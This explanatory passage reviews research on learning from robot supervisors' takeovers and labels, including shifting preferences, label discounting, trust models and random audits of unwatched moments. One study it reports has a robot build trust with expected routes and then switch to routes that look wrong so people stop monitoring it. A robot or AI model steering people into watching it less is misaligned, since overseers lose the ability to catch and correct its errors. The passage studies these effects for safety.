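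Misunderstanding a beginner is more serious when a robot acts on its conclusions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a simulated gambling task. A person faces four slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests a machine and a robot decides which one to play. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the suggestions. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total payout for five simulated strategies.

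| How the simulated person chooses | Help from a robot with the correct model | Help from a robot that assumes the person already knows the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines with high or uncertain payouts | +2.43 | +1.28 |
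| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, help from a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no help. If the person suggests the machine with the best record so far and the robot plays whichever one the person has suggested most often, a few unlucky payouts can provably make both abandon the best machine permanently. Even when the robot allowed for learning, every incorrect model of how the person learned also made matters worse for the first strategy in the table.

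Something similar could happen in a fleet. A new supervisor who takes over whenever an arm pauses never finds out that most pauses end by themselves. A scoring model fitted to those takeovers would send the supervisor to every paused arm, so the supervisor would be even less likely to find this out. But the people in both studies were simulated, and neither used takeovers.

### Switching between moods

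A supervisor may also want different things at different times. A usually patient driver may become aggressive after another car cuts in. Suppose a supervisor prefers the slower of two motions 90% of the time when calm, and the faster one 90% of the time when in a hurry. If both moods are equally common, the pooled answers split evenly, and a Bradley-Terry model would give the two motions equal scores even though the supervisor had a strong preference in each mood.

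Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, try to learn both sets of preferences and what makes a person switch. Each mood has its own reward function. After a stretch of driving $\xi$, the probability that the person's next mood is $j$ is

$$P(j \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{U_j(\xi)}}{\sum_m e^{U_m(\xi)}},$$

where $U_j(\xi)$ describes how strongly those events favour mood $j$. This is Luce's rule again, with moods in place of robots.

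Separate comparisons don't contain enough information to fit such a model, so the person answers linked questions. They watch a clip that sets the scene, choose between two ways it could continue, and then choose between two continuations of their first choice. In simulations with two distinct moods, the method recovered both sets of preferences from the answers to hundreds of these questions. It took longer to learn what caused the switches.

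The results from ten real people were less clear. The participants gave their highest ratings to driving based on the learned preferences, but each person's two moods were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different preferences and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. People may also switch moods less than the model assumes. The study provides stronger evidence that the method works when supervisors have distinct moods than that real supervisors have them.

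### A new person at the controls

A change of shift can alter the labels more abruptly than a change in one supervisor's mood. In the tunnel-exploration study by Jiang and colleagues, novices intervened earlier than experienced operators. Suppose the gap is 1.5, and a patient operator with a takeover threshold of 2 hands over to a novice with a threshold of 0.5. The takeover rate rises from 31% to 84%. If the model still uses a threshold of 2, its estimate of the gap doubles to 3, even though the robot hasn't changed.

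Corrections also vary with the supervisor. Experts in the tunnel study guided the robot away from the places where it had failed, and their choices of destination varied little. Novices and people with intermediate experience often chose destinations that led to unnecessary detours. In the recordings analysed by Teegavarapu and colleagues, a method that always prefers the human's action would learn from labels that were wrong about 30% of the time with one operator and 48% with another. Adjusting for timing alone would not account for this difference.

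### When the model decides where people look

A model that directs the supervisor's attention also affects which labels the engineer will have for the next model. The danger described here is based on reasoning about how the labels arise, not on experiments.

Suppose a fleet has 50 jams and 50 spills in a week, and a person would want to deal with all of them. An alarm catches 80% of the jams and 40% of the spills, and people look at a robot only when the alarm goes off. If the engineer treats every unwatched moment as evidence that the robot was fine, the log looks like this.

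| Problem | Labelled "needs help" | Labelled "fine" | Share labelled "needs help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Spill | 20 | 30 | 40% |

Suppose also that the next classifier cannot tell one jam from another, or one spill from another. It will learn these shares as probabilities. If it raises an alarm when the probability is above 50%, it will catch every jam and no spills. The next week, nobody sees a spill, so the log contains no sign that spills need help. The classifier may seem to have improved, because its predictions match the log perfectly.

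This loop occurs only if the model is retrained on labels it helped to select. Swamy and colleagues fit their scoring model once, to choices people made freely, so their experiment doesn't complete the loop. But they use the model to decide which robots the person will steer, and then retrain the robots' policy on the resulting demonstrations. If the model never picks robots with a certain problem, the retrained policy gets no new examples of how to solve it.

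The closest experiment involves robots that try to help a user before being asked. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) compares two arrangements. In one, the robot acts throughout, so its actions affect both the data it learns from and the situations in which it is tested. In the other, it only observes the user until the final five days, so its actions don't affect its training data. The comparison measures how much performance the robot loses by altering its own training data. One method, STREAK, did better with the altered data, which the researchers attribute to its continual learning as conditions change. A robot's influence on its own data therefore isn't always harmful. But these robots changed what happened around the user, whereas a fleet alarm also determines what people see, and a model can't adapt using labels that people never supply.

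### Giving old labels less weight

If a supervisor's standards drift, one remedy is to trust recent labels more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this to language models with a method called NS-DPO. It multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that shrinks with age. In terms of a reward $r$ for the present time $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \ln \sigma\big(r(a_i^+) - r(a_i^-)\big),$$

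where $t_i$ is when the person made comparison $i$, $a_i^+$ is the option they preferred and $a_i^-$ is the one they rejected. The weight $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At 1, every label would count equally and the loss would be the ordinary Bradley-Terry one.

Son and colleagues simulated a change of preferences by labelling older comparisons with one reward model and newer ones with another. When the change came late and affected most of the comparisons, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than methods that weighted every label equally. In another test, the labels shifted gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate, while the standard methods reached about 55%. Telling the model when each comparison had taken place made no meaningful difference. When preferences did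 not drift, NS-DPO performed as well as the standard method.

Giving older labels less weight means the model effectively learns from fewer labels. With $\gamma = 0.95$, which Son and colleagues used in several experiments, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. However long the log is, the weights never add up to more than 20 steps' worth of new labels. If a step is one day and a supervisor makes ten comparisons a day, the model never has the equivalent of more than 200 new comparisons. That many were enough for Hejna and Sadigh's easiest simulated tasks, but only after pretraining on 1.5 million others. With $n$ labels, the guaranteed limit on NS-DPO's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for standard methods when preferences stay fixed. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times.

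Son and colleagues had enough data for this, with at least 10,000 training comparisons in some tests, but they did not test the method on robots. The closest evidence from supervised behaviour is Ji and Chen's work on game-playing programs, where comparing only ratings given within five seconds of each other worked better than comparing ratings from the whole session.

Discounting also assumes that the latest labels are the best guide. This suits a supervisor who is learning the job or has changed their mind, but not one who is tired at the end of a shift, because their least careful labels get the most weight. With two operators on alternating shifts, the model would keep drifting towards the judgements of whoever worked last. It could also forget rare dangers as it discounts, say, a year-old accident, much as Saunders and colleagues' game-playing agents returned to catastrophic actions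 once they no longer saw examples of them.

### Modelling the supervisor as well as the robot

Another approach is to model the supervisor's changes explicitly, as Basu and colleagues do for moods and Giles and Chan do for learning. Neither method has been tested on a physical robot, and only the first involved real people.

Trust models have come closer to practical use, though so far in simulation. Mangalindan and Srivastava used theirs to decide when the robot should ask for help. The robot estimated the person's trust and engagement from their interruptions and tracking scores, and planned five trials ahead. It always collected items by itself when the path was clear. When an obstacle was in the way, it asked for help if engagement or trust was low. Five people worked with this robot and with one that never asked. They interrupted the robot that asked 16 times and the other 23 times,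 and their median scores were 65.75 and 57, respectively. Interruptions fell partly because people can't interrupt a robot that has already stopped to ask.

To earn trust, Zahedi and colleagues' robot first took the routes that people expected in a game played on a grid map. Once their trust was high, it switched to more efficient routes that looked wrong on their map. The researchers divided 79 people among four versions of the robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the final round was 0.74 with the trust-building strategy, 0.55 when the robot chose between the two kinds of route at random, and 0.39 when it always took the efficient one.

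Both systems use a trust model to change what the robot does, not to correct how an engineer interprets takeovers. Zahedi and colleagues' aim even conflicts with collecting labels, since their robot benefits when people stop monitoring it. They note that stopping is acceptable only if the robot's model of the task is correct.

To correct the labels, an engineer could replace the fixed cost in the probit formula with one that depends on trust and workload, $\Phi\big(g - c(T, G)\big)$. However, takeover data can still identify only the difference between the gap and the cost. The engineer could separate the two by occasionally staging the same test situation with an unchanged robot policy. The gap then stays fixed, so a fall in takeovers from 69% to 31% must come from the supervisor. About 25 repetitions in each period would usually be enough to detect a change that large, although supervisors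 might start to recognise the test. None of these studies tested this proposal.

### One model for each person

Fitting a separate model to each operator would prevent one operator's habits from distorting predictions about another. Swamy and colleagues did this for the twelve participants in their simulated task, but they did not compare the separate models with a shared one, and their trial on real robots had only one supervisor. The benefit of separate models therefore remains unknown.

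Williams and colleagues made that comparison, although for trust rather than takeovers. They fitted models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. A single model for everyone had larger worst-case errors than the individual models. But models for the two smaller groups, people who lost trust quickly and people who gained it quickly, had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models. The researchers think people responded differently in the second session, so the individual models had fitted the first too closely. A personal model still relies on the person responding the same way over time, and it has less data to average out a bad day.

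Grouping similar supervisors may therefore be a better starting point, especially for someone new. An engineer would need only enough labels from the new supervisor to decide which group that person belongs to. The evidence is thin, because the group that gained quickly contained only about four people and the test covered a single later session.

### Checking the silent moments

None of these methods can recover labels for problems that nobody saw. To catch those problems, someone has to watch robots when no alarm has gone off, and the log has to record that they were watching.

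In the example with jams and spills, suppose people respond to every alarm and also check a random 10% of the moments without one. On average, they will see three of the 30 missed spills. The engineer removes the unwatched moments from the training data, instead of labelling them "fine", and gives each remaining label the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(\text{someone was watching})}.$$

Labels that follow an alarm have a weight of 1, and labels from random checks have a weight of 10. The three spills found by random checks then count as 30. Adding the 20 that set off the alarm gives the true total of 50, so the next classifier learns that spills need help.

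This remedy, like the loop it is meant to break, is based on reasoning rather than a robot experiment. The correction works only on average, and in the example there is about a 4% chance that none of the 30 missed spills gets checked. Rare failures are harder to catch. In Saunders and colleagues' work, catastrophes eventually fell to about one in 100,000 observations, and checking a random tenth of the observations would miss about nine in ten catastrophes. An engineer could check more often when a situation looks unfamiliar or a mistake would be serious, as long as the log records the probability of each check so that the weights remain correct.
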